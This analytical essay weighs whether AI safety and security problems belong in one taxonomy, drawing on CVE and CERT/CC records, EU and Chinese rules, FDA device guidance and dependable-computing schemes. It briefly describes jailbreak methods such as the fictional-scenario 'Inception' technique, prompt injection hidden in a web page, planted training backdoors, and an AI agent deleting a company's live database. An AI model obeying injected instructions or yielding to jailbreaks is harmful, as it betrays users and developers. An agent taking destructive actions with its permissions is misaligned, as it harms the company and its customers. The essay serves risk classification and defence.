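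A CVE record must identify an affected product, and the flaw must let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. In this case the product was Copilot, and the policy was that strangers may not read a company's files. The CVE programme normally gives two flaws separate identifiers if engineers could fix one without fixing the other, though it can issue an identifier before a fix exists.

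Microsoft's repair blocked one way to get data out of Copilot, but it did not fix language models' general weakness in distinguishing data from instructions. The identifier therefore refers to a particular weakness in Copilot, and another company's assistant with the same general weakness would need its own record.

Jailbreaks are harder to record in this way, but the CERT Coordination Center has published some as vulnerabilities. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) describes a method of asking the model questions set in a particular period of history. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) includes "Inception", in which the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then adapts it into another where the model acts as if it had no safeguards.

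These notes show that an established security body is willing to call a jailbreak a vulnerability. However, the notes are numbered under the centre's own system, and publishing one is separate from issuing a CVE identifier. A coordination centre exists partly to warn several suppliers about a shared problem, so it has good reason to publish a jailbreak method that works on many companies' models.

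The weapon request meets the conditions for a record only if they are read loosely. The product is easy to name. The policy is the developer's rule against giving weapon instructions, but whether this is a security policy is the same dispute as whether a jailbreak breaches integrity. Counting vulnerabilities by possible fixes is harder. If a developer trains its model to resist the fictional scenario and a user then gets through by changing the novel to a stage play, engineers could call this a new flaw or an incomplete repair of the old one, and the number of recorded vulnerabilities would depend on their choice.

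The wrong dose does not belong in a catalogue of vulnerabilities unless someone could exploit the error to bypass a security policy. The chatbot could make a different mistake for each medicine, age and weight, and correcting one would leave the others. A hospital would learn more from a record of how often the chatbot gets doses wrong than from an identifier for each wrong answer.

### European law

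The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by type of system or model, not by whether a case belongs to safety or security. For systems classed as high-risk, such as some medical devices, Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. Under cybersecurity, it lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It also requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" trying to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

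The hidden instruction fits that wording well if the email assistant is part of a high-risk system, because the web page's author is an outsider who alters what the assistant does. Most email assistants are not high-risk, so Article 15 would not cover the same attack on them, though other European laws on data protection or product security might.

Under the EU AI Act, a user who asks for help with a weapon is not obviously a third party, because the provider invited the user to type. Article 9 covers such requests more clearly for high-risk systems, since it requires providers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. But a general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so the more relevant duties are in Article 55, which applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must conduct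 adversarial testing, reduce large-scale risks to society, and protect their models from cyberattack.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks they must assess. The code lists resistance to jailbreaks under safety measures and protection against model theft under security measures. A developer that follows it would therefore treat the weapon request as a safety problem, even though a user deliberately caused it.

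How the law treats the wrong dose depends on what the provider sells the chatbot for. A system for calculating children's doses may be a medical device and, if an outside body has to approve it, a high-risk AI system. Its errors would then fall under the accuracy requirement in Article 15, which also contains the rules on attacks. If a parent gets the same wrong number from a general chatbot, Article 15 probably does not apply.

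Article 9 also requires providers to manage only the risks that they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving people adequate technical information. The provider of a dosing system could add a table of maximum doses, so it could hardly claim that the error was beyond its control.

### The Chinese standard

China comes closer to a single scheme. Its basic security requirements for generative AI services cover forbidden content, inaccurate answers, training data and technical defences in one document. Grouping these is easier in Chinese, which has one common word for both safety and security. The requirements began as a technical document, TC260-003, in 2024 and became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025.

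An annex lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of particular services. The last group covers inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive uses such as medical information, so it includes the wrong dose if the chatbot offers such a service. The weapon request would probably fall under the first group, which includes threats to national security and the promotion of violence and terrorism.

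The 2024 document also tells providers to monitor inputs for malicious attacks, including injection attacks. It lists these with older threats to websites, so "injection" may mean ordinary code injection, but a provider could reasonably apply the duty to instructions hidden in a model's input. Other provisions call for separate training and operating environments and for regular security audits of code.

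One document covers all three cases but does not prescribe a single remedy for them. For forbidden content, the 2024 text required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. Both figures are averages over prepared questions, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The test also does not measure whether the email assistant obeys commands in web pages.

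The document can be so broad because it makes one party, the service provider, responsible for the whole service. A company running a bug bounty can instead send content complaints to another department or refer a flaw in a model to the model's developer. Microsoft, for example, asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI.

### A difference in kind or in who can fix it

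These organisations often disagree about whether a case belongs under safety or security. They would probably agree more often if they were recognising a natural difference between the two. OpenAI handles hidden instructions under safety, while Microsoft handles them under security. The European code treats resistance to jailbreaks as a safety measure, but CERT/CC publishes jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The organisations agree much more about how to respond to a case than about how to classify it. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all pay for reports of injections that harm another user, and none offers a public reward for an ordinary jailbreak.

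This pattern depends partly on who can fix the problem. Google's contrast between loopholes and abuse concerns how problems are fixed, as does OpenAI's reason for excluding disallowed content. Universal jailbreaks are the best evidence. They involve the same kind of act, attacker and possible victims as ordinary jailbreaks, but they become worth paying for when a particular team has a safeguard to test and can use the result to improve it.

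Whether a flaw can be repaired doesn't fully explain which reports companies pay for, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection either. Companies still pay for reports of it, partly because they can close the route an attacker used and partly because the attack has a clear victim. Google and Microsoft both make the reward depend on harm to someone other than the attacker. This test is close to a distinction in kind, but it concerns who is harmed and doesn't match either of the usual definitions of security. It also leaves out strangers whom a weapon might kill, since they don't use the product and the harm may come much later.

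The number of reports probably matters as well. Anyone can produce a rude or false answer in a few minutes, and a company that paid for each one would soon have more claims than it could read. A reporting button inside the product works better for these reports, because staff can look for patterns in thousands of complaints without assessing each one separately.

When a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the person best placed to fix the error often works for a different company from the one that runs the bounty. The model's developer can reduce dosing errors in general but can't guarantee that the next answer will be correct. A company that builds a children's medicine service on the model can add its own dose check. An error that the developer turns away as a "content issue" could be an ordinary software fault for that company, with a known product, a specific repair and an engineer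 to assign to it.

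## The arguments for and against a single taxonomy

Anyone who writes a taxonomy for other people to use has to justify grouping or separating harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks, whereas a company running a bug bounty only has to decide what to pay for. Supporters of a single taxonomy argue that attacks cause many of the harms, that separate lists leave gaps, and that shared terms help people report incidents. Opponents argue that a single list counts the same event several times, that accidents and attacks need different remedies, and that content rules rest on contested values. They add that one concern may crowd out the others.

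A "single taxonomy" may mean one document, one dividing principle or one kind of problem. Most of these arguments hold for only some of those meanings.

### Attacks cause many of the harms

One argument for a single taxonomy is about causes:

1. Many of the harms that AI systems do begin with an attack.
2. Someone who studies only the attack, or only the harm, will misunderstand such an event.
3. So one taxonomy should cover both.

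*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to device makers, cites a 2020 attack on a German hospital. Criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, and patients had to go to another hospital. A record that listed only the locked computers would leave out the patients whose treatment was delayed.

Safety flaws can also lead to attacks. Lin and colleagues count a predictable bias in a model as a safety flaw and point out that propagandists can exploit it. Repairing the flaw may create a new weakness for attackers to find. Lin and colleagues also note that an emergency shutdown switch is a safety device that needs protection from attackers. Nobody can responsibly certify that the switch makes a system safe without knowing how easily an intruder could disable it.

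The first premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because one event can cause another without being the same kind of event. A burst pipe can start an electrical fire, but plumbers and electricians do different jobs and work from different lists of faults.

Many cases also involve only an attack or only a harm. A jailbreak may produce only useless advice, and a model that gives the wrong dose for a child can cause harm without any attack. A taxonomy built around the chain from attack to harm would describe a hidden instruction that leads to harm well, but it would leave half the entry blank in these two cases.

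The shutdown switch example is a better argument for combining the lists, because the safety engineer needs to know about possible attacks even if none has happened yet. But she could get that information from a separate list of attacks if she knew it existed and could tell which entries applied to her switch.

### Separate lists leave gaps

Another argument for a single taxonomy is that analysts tend to look for the problems on their own list, so a safety analyst whose list contains only accidents may never think about attackers. Supporters conclude that accidents and attacks should be on the same list.

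Their best evidence comes from medical devices. American safety rules already covered these devices when the FDA published *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014). The FDA advised manufacturers to list every cybersecurity risk they had considered, intentional or unintentional, justify each control, and include a table linking the controls to the risks. Since 29 March 2023, anyone seeking permission to sell an internet-capable device with software vulnerable to attack has had to show by law how it meets certain security requirements.

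Qi and colleagues conclude that medical device manufacturers had not been considering security in their risk assessments. The FDA, however, said it issued its 2014 guidance because more devices now had wireless and internet connections. It also said the guidance supplemented earlier cybersecurity advice for networked devices that contain off-the-shelf software. Part of the gap in the risk assessments therefore probably came from changes in the devices, not from how anyone had classified the risks.

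The medical-device case also doesn't show that separate lists were at fault. Manufacturers had a general duty to analyse risk that didn't name attackers. In 2014 the FDA added cybersecurity to the existing risk analysis. By 2026 it was recommending a safety assessment and a "separate, accompanying security risk assessment". The FDA still calls cybersecurity part of device safety, but says that managing security risks is distinct from managing safety risks and that the two processes should inform each other.

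One reason to add a security assessment is threat modelling, a systematic search for ways someone could attack a device. The FDA expects threat modelling to find risks from suppliers, maintenance and disposal that a traditional safety assessment might overlook. It gives no figures on how many such risks manufacturers have found, so its advice rests on its judgement as an experienced regulator.

The word count from Meta's Llama 2 report, in which "safety" appears far more often than "security", is also weak support for a single taxonomy. Even if the count shows neglect of attackers, that neglect occurred in a document organised around one broad word. Qi and colleagues use the count to warn against conflating safety and security. A better test of whether Meta neglected attackers would be to count the experiments in which its staff tried to defeat the model's safeguards, whatever the report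 called them.

Mapping separate lists to each other can close some gaps without merging the lists, and Cisco already uses mappings. Its framework includes one list of 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect models to outside tools) and another of 22 threats to the supply chain. Chang and colleagues map both lists to the main taxonomy's objectives and techniques. An engineer who inspects model files can work from the supply-chain list and look up what an attacker might gain from each threat. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into their safety assessment.

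But a mapping can't help with a problem that both lists omit, such as the deleted database in Cisco's 2025 edition. Merging the lists would not have revealed the omission either, so someone had to notice it and write a new class.

### Shared terms and incident reports

The argument from reporting is that organisations should use one taxonomy for harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks because a single incident may involve all three, and organisations can learn from each other's incidents only if they describe them in the same terms. Chang and colleagues claim that a common language for risk lets people describe incidents consistently and share information within and between organisations.

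This is plausible, given how differently OpenAI and Hugging Face could have recorded the same break-in. But one example of possible confusion doesn't show that a shared taxonomy would reduce it. Chang and colleagues cite another work to support their claim but report no measurements of their own.

Lin and colleagues expect a similar benefit from the opposite policy. They think clearly distinguishing safety from security would help engineers, lawyers and policymakers understand one another. Both predictions could be right, because both depend mainly on people agreeing on definitions. For example, two hospitals can agree on what "jailbreak" means and still keep jailbreaks and dosing errors in separate registers.

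An experiment could test whether a single taxonomy makes it easier to match reports of the same incident. Researchers would collect 100 incidents that two organisations had each reported from their own side, making 200 reports. They would remove the names and ask three groups of analysts to classify the reports. One group would use a single taxonomy, another would use two taxonomies with shared definitions, and the last would use each organisation's own terms. The researchers would then count how many of the 100 pairs someone could match from each group's labels, and how many false matches the labels produced.

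Suppose that the single taxonomy led to 80 correct matches, two taxonomies with shared definitions led to 78, and the organisations' own terms led to 50. Almost all the benefit would then come from the shared definitions, and a glossary would do nearly as well as a merged taxonomy. Researchers who didn't test the two taxonomies with shared definitions would wrongly credit the whole improvement to the merger.

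Shared terms help only if people apply them the same way. Cisco merged jailbreaks with prompt injection partly because it expected its own researchers to disagree about which was which. Two organisations can adopt the same taxonomy and still label the same attack differently, so an organisation that receives a report labelled "jailbreak" needs to know how reliably the sender uses the word.

### Counting one event several times

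Opponents of a single taxonomy object that a mixed list gives misleading totals:

1. People who count threats need to count each event once.
2. "Jailbreak" is a method, "no check on the model's output" is a weakness, and "weapon instructions" is a result.
3. The same event often involves a method, a weakness and a result.
4. So a list that contains all three will count many events more than once.

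Suppose a company records 100 events in a year, all of which ended in a harmful output, and in 40 of them the user jailbroke the model. If the company's taxonomy lists harmful outputs and jailbreaks as separate threats, it will record 100 harmful outputs and 40 jailbreaks, or 140 entries. The next year there are again 100 harmful outputs, but only 20 involve a jailbreak, so the total falls to 120. A manager might report that threats have fallen by 14 per cent, although the number of harmful outputs has not changed.

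An analyst who used Cisco's 2025 taxonomy to count attacks could count the same attack more than once. The taxonomy lists each technique under one objective, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. For example, they list prompt injection that involves several agents under goal hijacking, but an attacker could also use it to steal data or to gain the powers of an agent with more privileges. If an attack served all three objectives, an analyst who recorded each one would make three entries for it.

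Lin and colleagues suggest why the overlap is so common. They describe a security problem as having three elements: an asset that someone values, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. Every attack of this kind has all three, so it can be filed under at least three headings in a list that mixes assets, adversaries and vulnerabilities.

The company can avoid the false total by giving each incident its own number and counting incidents instead of entries. Its total would then be 100 in both years, and it could still see that jailbreaks had fallen from 40 to 20. Double counting matters much less for planning tests. A tester who finds the same attack under two headings may waste an afternoon trying it twice, but she won't miss anything. Double counting is therefore a good reason not to draw statistics directly from a mixed list, but it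 doesn't rule out using the list for testing.

### Average loss and worst loss

A more technical objection is that accidents and attacks need different measures of risk. An engineer studying accidents wants to know how much harm a system does on average in expected use, while one studying attacks wants to know the most harm an adversary can force it to do. Qi and colleagues explain this difference in terms of how developers train and test models, but it also applies to a finished system.

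Let L(x) be the harm that a system is expected to do when it receives input x, p(x) the share of ordinary inputs that are x, and A the set of inputs that an attacker could bring about. The two measures are:

average loss = the sum of p(x) × L(x), over all inputs x

worst-case loss = the maximum of L(x), over inputs x in A

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose whenever a prompt contains a certain misspelling of a medicine's name, and one prompt in a million contains it. If the chatbot receives ten million prompts a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers a day by accident. But an attacker who learned of the misspelling could publish a web page inviting parents to copy a question that contains it, and every parent who did so would get the dangerous answer.

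Now suppose the chatbot has another fault that randomly spoils one answer in 10,000, however anyone words the question. It causes 1,000 accidents a day, but an attacker can't make it happen more often.

| Fault | Average loss per prompt | Accidents per day | Worst-case loss per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.000001 | 10 | 1 |
| Random slip | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

The random slip causes 100 times as much loss on average as the misspelling, but the misspelling's worst-case loss is 10,000 times as large. A company that ranked all its faults by either measure alone would put one of these two faults much too low.

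The same difference affects how people judge safeguards such as watermarks, which are hidden patterns that developers can add to a model's text for software to detect. Qi and colleagues point out that watermarks may help platforms label machine-written text when nobody is trying to hide its origin. But a determined spammer can remove a watermark, since for any watermarked document there is in theory another with the same meaning and no watermark. Watermarking is therefore useful when judged by the average case and may be useless when judged by the worst case. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers may write rules suited to labelling text in ordinary use and expect them to work against determined spammers.

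Security researchers also judge defences more harshly. According to Qi and colleagues, they largely discount a defence once someone finds a single adaptive attack that gets past it. By that standard, a filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of ordinary mistakes would fail if one known trick defeated it, even though a hospital could still have good reason to install it.

One might try to combine the measures. If a share q of prompts comes from people whom an attacker has led to use the misspelling, then:

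expected loss = (1 − q) × average loss + q × worst-case loss

The chatbot will give about 20 dangerous answers a day because of the misspelling if q is one in a million, and about 1,010 if q is one in 10,000. The number depends almost entirely on q. Nobody knows q in advance, and it could rise overnight if the web page became popular.

The FDA seems to have come to a similar view. In 2014 it told manufacturers to assess the likelihood that someone would exploit a weakness. By 2026 it was telling them that they cannot quantify the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, and should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could exploit the weakness. Before a product goes on sale, manufacturers may either assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption.

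There is no reliable way to reduce accidents and attacks to one number. But a company can record two numbers for each fault in one register, much as NIST's guide to risk assessment uses separate scales for attacks and accidents. The FDA notes that a device with a high software risk may have a low cybersecurity risk, and vice versa, so a reader needs both numbers. For example, a simple thermometer with no connections needs fewer security controls than one that is on a network or helps control a critical process, even if both measure temperature equally well.

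Keeping the accuracy figures and the attack figures together even has some advantage. Training against attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up if the two figures are in different reports.

### Contested values

Some people would limit a threat taxonomy to attacks and leave harmful outputs to others, because they don't want engineers to settle moral and political questions. They argue that whether an output is harmful depends on values that reasonable people and governments disagree about, and that a threat taxonomy is useful only if many organisations accept it.

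One concern about a single taxonomy is that people disagree about which content is harmful. Few people would object to Cisco including child exploitation in its list of harmful content, but the list also includes profanity, environmental harm, and "Social Division and Polarization". A speech that one reader considers divisive may be ordinary political argument to another. Many governments would also reject the "core socialist values" in China's standard.

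Even technical subjects require such judgements. Chang and colleagues write that the line between teaching cybersecurity and helping someone attack a computer can be subtle. They advise companies to block attack code while allowing legitimate discussion of security. Two companies that follow this advice could reasonably disagree about whether a model should explain a recently discovered weakness in detail.

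But security policies are also choices. A company decides who may read its files, and an act counts as unauthorised only because somebody refused to authorise it. The FDA told manufacturers that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a medical device that people need in an emergency. A password protects such a device from intruders, but it may also delay a doctor who has never used the device. Deciding how much delay to accept is a value judgement, although most people would call it a security decision.

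Most people agree that a company may decide who reads its own files, but fewer agree that it may decide what the public can read about politics or sex. The objection therefore has some merit, though it applies more to rules about content than to a list of subjects. A taxonomy can include "sexual content" without specifying whether a model may produce it, so a publisher of novels and a school can set different rules for the same category.

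This works less well for categories whose names contain a judgement. Two analysts have to agree that speech is hateful before they can record a case as "hate speech". For the provoked slur, they could instead record the words used and the group insulted, and let each company decide whether the words break its policy. This would be less convenient, but analysts with different politics would be more likely to produce the same record.

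### Remedies, expertise and liability

Another objection is that a taxonomy should group problems that the same people can solve in the same way. Accidents and attacks call for different remedies and specialists, so under this argument they should be in different taxonomies.

Qi and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where safety officials enforce technical standards and check that crews follow procedures. Security officials screen passengers and cargo, reinforce cockpit doors and put air police on flights. The two groups have different training and resources. Qi and colleagues see a similar difference in AI, where safety work often requires an understanding of how technology affects society, and security work requires people who can think like an attacker.

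Lin and colleagues extend the argument to regulation, suggesting that safety rules should emphasise testing before release, while security rules should require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. A regulator who treated the wrong dose and the planted backdoor alike might require a company to plan for intruders when its main problem was a lack of pharmacists.

The first premise would also divide attacks from one another, however, because their remedies differ too. A developer can reduce the risk of a planted backdoor by checking where training data came from, but that does nothing about the hidden instruction, which arrives long after training. Hardly anyone thinks these two attacks need separate taxonomies. Landwehr and colleagues even saw the difference in remedies as a reason to keep malicious and accidental flaws together.

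The specialists also need to know what the others are doing. The FDA warns manufacturers that a control for one type of risk may create a risk of the other type, as the emergency password does. Lin and colleagues, who want a firm distinction between safety and security, also want safety engineers, security experts, lawyers and social scientists to work in the same teams. They recommend testing and monitoring for both accidents and attacks.

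Legal liability is a further reason that people might give for separation:

1. A company may be liable for harm from a model that had no safeguards, but not for harm that a user caused by defeating good ones.
2. A taxonomy that separates attacks from other failures shows which of these happened.
3. So the taxonomy should separate them.

The first premise is Qi and colleagues' tentative 2024 reading of American law, and the law may have changed since. Other countries may have different rules, so the premise would be a poor foundation for an international taxonomy.

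The second premise is also weak. Under the first premise, the quality of the safeguards matters as well as whether there was an attacker. Suppose a user jailbreaks two companies' models to get weapon instructions. One company used the best protection available, and the other used a list of forbidden words that was easy to get round. A court might well treat the companies differently. Qi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was unclear what a standard of reasonable operational security for AI would look like. Until there is such a standard, classifying an incident as a jailbreak will do little to help a court decide who should pay.

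A court would learn less from the company's taxonomy than from a record of which safeguards the company had, what the user did to get past them, and what its competitors were using at the time. The company could keep that record under one taxonomy or two.

### One concern crowding out the other

The last objection is that if accidents and attacks share one label, staff may work on only one and still claim to have covered both. Companies and governments have limited time and money, and people tend to work on the problems they already understand.

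Qi and colleagues describe how a team that focuses on either attackers or accidents could neglect the other. A team that thinks mainly about attackers may reject a simple safeguard because a determined adversary could get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents. For example, the team might dismiss a warning that appears beside unusually high doses because an attacker could find a way to suppress it, leaving ordinary parents without the warning. A team that thinks mainly about accidents may add the warning without considering what an attacker could do.

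People who design institutions have had the same worry. Qi and colleagues mention a US National AI Advisory Committee panel on what the American AI Safety Institute should cover. Some participants worried about expanding the definition of AI safety, while others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a wider scope.

The evidence from medical devices and Llama 2 fits this objection rather well. In both cases, critics think people working under the heading of safety neglected attackers. But the evidence has the same weaknesses here as it had in support of merging the lists, since devices were changing and a word count is a crude measure.

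But separation can also lead to neglect. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for laws on "AI safety" and take the term to include attacks. Legislators who are used to treating safety and security separately then pass a law that covers only accidents. Nobody writes rules for attacks, because the academics think the law covers them and the legislators think they are someone else's job. Something similar seems to have happened in testing. Qi and colleagues say that the people who first tested language models for harmful behaviour seldom tried the kinds of attack that AI security researchers already commonly studied.

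Nuclear power has a longer history of separating safety from security, which negotiators dealt with in separate talks and treaties. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the safety and security communities would benefit from working together and sharing more of what they know. This shows that an organisation with long experience of the arrangement saw room for improvement, though not how much harm the separation had done.

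A neglected concern is probably easier to notice when each concern has its own named section in a shared document. A manufacturer that follows the FDA's current advice submits a security report as well as its safety assessment, so a reviewer can see if either is missing. An AI developer could similarly report results for ordinary use and for deliberate attack side by side. The developer could still do one of the two badly, but readers would notice if it left one out.

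### Which arguments apply to which reading

The arguments look more opposed than they are, because many of them concern different readings of "one taxonomy".

| Argument | One document | One dividing principle | One kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks cause harms | Supports it, though links between documents may do | Little bearing | No support |
| Separate lists leave gaps | Supports it, if each concern has its own heading | Little bearing | No support |
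| Shared terms help reporting | Supports shared definitions | Little bearing | No support |
| One event counts several times | An objection only to careless counting | A strong objection to a mixed list | Little bearing |
| Measures of risk differ | No objection, if the document records both | Little bearing | A strong objection |
| Content rules rest on values | Some objection, if many countries have to adopt it | Little bearing | Some objection, since different people should set the rules |
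| Remedies, expertise and liability differ | No objection | Little bearing | A fairly strong objection |
| One concern crowds out the other | An objection to a single label, but not to named parts | Little bearing | Some objection |

Someone could therefore accept every argument for one document and every argument against treating the three as one kind of problem. Qi and colleagues come close to this. Their paper has two taxonomies, one of safety problems such as overconfidence and excessive reliance on AI, and one of security problems, organised by confidentiality, integrity and availability. They deliberately keep the two from overlapping, then discuss cases that need both. Chang and colleagues start from the opposite view, that attacks and harmful content should not be separate concerns, but also end up with one document in two parts.

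The case for a single dividing principle is much weaker. None of the three arguments for a single taxonomy supports such a principle, because a document can link attacks to harms, fill gaps and define its terms without dividing everything in the same way. The argument about double counting does support one, at least for people who want statistics, but a list of harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks can't meet their need. They would have to classify every event by the same question, such as who or what set off the harm.

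## Classifying by several independent labels

A list that mixes methods with results can count the same event twice. An analyst can avoid this by giving each event several labels, each answering a separate question. For the weapon request, one label would record that a user started it and another that strangers may suffer, so nobody has to choose between "jailbreak" and "harmful output". Computer reliability engineers have long classified faults this way, using a scheme that includes both accidents and attacks.

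### The precedent in dependable computing

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a dependable system as one whose service people can justifiably trust. It describes how two research communities converged. Dependability researchers realised that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem, while security researchers, who had concentrated on confidentiality, gave more weight to integrity and availability. Carl Landwehr, a co-author, had classified program flaws by three separate questions in 1994.

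The 2004 scheme classifies every fault from eight viewpoints. Three are whether the fault arose during development or use, inside or outside the system, and from nature or human action. The other five are whether the fault affects hardware or software, whether anyone meant harm, whether the act was deliberate, whether the fault resulted from accident or incompetence, and whether it is permanent or temporary.

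Avižienis and colleagues treat malice and deliberateness as separate viewpoints, which helps classify the provoked slur. Their scheme has a class for deliberate acts without malice, such as those of an operator who breaks a procedure without realising the damage it may cause. A user who only wants a funny screenshot could fit there, and so could a tester who jailbreaks a model to report the flaw.

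The scheme also separates an attack from the weakness that lets it succeed. If an intruder runs a script that exploits a programming mistake, the script is an external, malicious fault and the mistake is an internal, non-malicious one. In the hidden-instruction case, the planted command is external and malicious, while the assistant's failure to tell data from instructions is internal and unintended.

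Avižienis and colleagues call all of these "threats", but acknowledge that security specialists usually use the word more narrowly. In their terms, an attack is a malicious external fault, so it is one of many kinds of threat.

The scheme is older than today's agents, and its labels don't fit the deleted database well. The agent's decision was not a natural event like a power surge. An analyst could call it human-made, because people built the agent and gave it permission to delete things, but that label would obscure the fact that no person chose to delete the database.

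### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues also divide each event into stages. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

Suppose the wrong dose began when someone carelessly listed an adult's dose as a child's on a web page, and the developer then trained the chatbot on that page. The false figure is the fault. The error is what the model learned from that figure, and later the wrong number in the answer it is preparing. The failure happens when the chatbot shows that number to the parent.

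The learned mistake may lie dormant for months, until someone asks about that medicine. If the company checks every dose against a table, it can catch the wrong number before the parent sees it, so the error never becomes a failure of the product. If the parent sees the number but a nurse spots the mistake, the product has failed but the child is unharmed. Avižienis and colleagues grade the consequences of a failure on a separate scale, from minor to catastrophic.

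A failure of one system can also be a fault for another. If a hospital's prescribing program copied the chatbot's answer, the chatbot's failure would be an external fault for that program. Likewise, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a failure of OpenAI's test became an external fault for Hugging Face, so both companies' records of the incident can be correct even if they label it differently.

These stages help explain why the three disputed terms fit together badly. A harmful output is usually a failure, while a jailbreak is a fault that comes from outside. Integrity attacks are also faults, and they may enter during use, as a hidden instruction does, or during development, as a planted backdoor does. One scheme can include all three terms, but it should not list them as alternatives.

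Even with these stages, people who disagree about what a chatbot should refuse will also disagree about when it has failed. A model without safeguards that explains how to make a weapon may be doing what its developer intended, and if so, it has not obviously failed. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, even if the written specification is wrong, and they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

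### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository applies a similar approach to AI. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks in *The AI risk repository* (2026). They wanted a common frame of reference, but found that some frameworks explained how risks arise while others listed kinds of harm, and that the categories of one type did not suit the other. So they built "two intersecting taxonomies", one for causes and one for areas of harm. The database has grown since August 2024, when its first version had about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

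The first taxonomy has three labels, and each risk gets exactly one value for each.

| Label | Values and their share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Who acted | An AI system 42%, a human 38%, other 21% |
| Whether the outcome was intended | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, neither about 30% |
| When | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The remaining 30 per cent, calculated by subtracting the two published figures for intent, covers risks whose original descriptions did not make the intent clear. For example, a framework may list leaks of private data as a risk without specifying whether the leaks are accidents or thefts. Such risks would have no obvious place in a taxonomy that first divided accidents from attacks. These percentages describe what people have written about, so they do not show how often accidents and attacks happen.

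The distribution is different in records of actual incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows the same labels on 988 incidents, of which 560 are labelled unintentional, 416 intentional and only 12 neither. Investigators know more about a particular event than a framework's author knows about a general risk. But a program assigned these labels, and it may have marked some incidents as intentional or unintentional where a careful person would have left the question open.

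The label for intent also seems ambiguous about whose intention it covers. The program labeled an AI system as the main cause of 699 incidents, which leaves 289 with a human or other cause. It marked 416 incidents as intentional, so at least 127 of those must also have been labeled as mainly caused by an AI system. Either the program attributed intentions to AI systems, or it recorded the intention of someone other than the main cause. A label for intent should therefore identify the person whose intention it records.

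The second taxonomy divides risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and socioeconomic harm, with 24 subdomains. It is not fully independent of the first, because an analyst who files the weapon request under the domain "Malicious actors and misuse" has already answered the question about intent. Slattery and colleagues say the domains overlap, so their coders chose the most relevant one for each risk. A coder would have to make that choice for the wrong dose, which could be either false information or a lack of capability.

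### Five labels for the six cases

Neither scheme has a label for every point in dispute, but an analyst can assemble a small set of labels from several published schemes. The five below are one such set, and no organisation has tested them together.

- **What started the event** combines two of the MIT labels, who acted and whether they meant to. The test is whether someone acted deliberately, since malice is harder to establish.
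- **Whose authority the event overrode** comes from work that separates jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose instructions the attacker defeats.
- **Which weakness was involved** corresponds to the internal faults in the 2004 scheme. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, likewise record vulnerabilities separately from incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.
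- **Which property the system lost** uses confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds reliability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as continuity of correct service.
- **Who suffered, and how** could draw on Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*. They list more than 66 kinds of harm, with a separate list of possible victims, and suggest considering how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

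| Case | What started it | Authority overridden | Weakness | Property lost | Who suffered, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The model's error; no deliberate act known | Nobody's | Poor medical knowledge and no dose check | Reliability | The child, through illness or injury |
| Weapon request | A user, deliberately | The developer's | Refusals that fail for some wordings | Integrity, if refusing is part of the model's function | Strangers, if someone builds the weapon |
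| Hidden instruction | A third party, deliberately | The user's | No firm separation of data from instructions | Integrity, then confidentiality | The user, through loss of privacy |
| Planted backdoor | A third party, deliberately | The developer's | Unchecked training data | Integrity | Perhaps nobody until someone uses the trigger |
| Provoked slur | A user, deliberately | The deploying company's, if it forbade such output | Refusals that fail for some wordings | Integrity, on the same condition as the weapon request | The people insulted, and the company's reputation |
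| Deleted database | The agent's own action | The company's | Permission to delete live data | Integrity and availability of the data | The company and its customers, through lost data |

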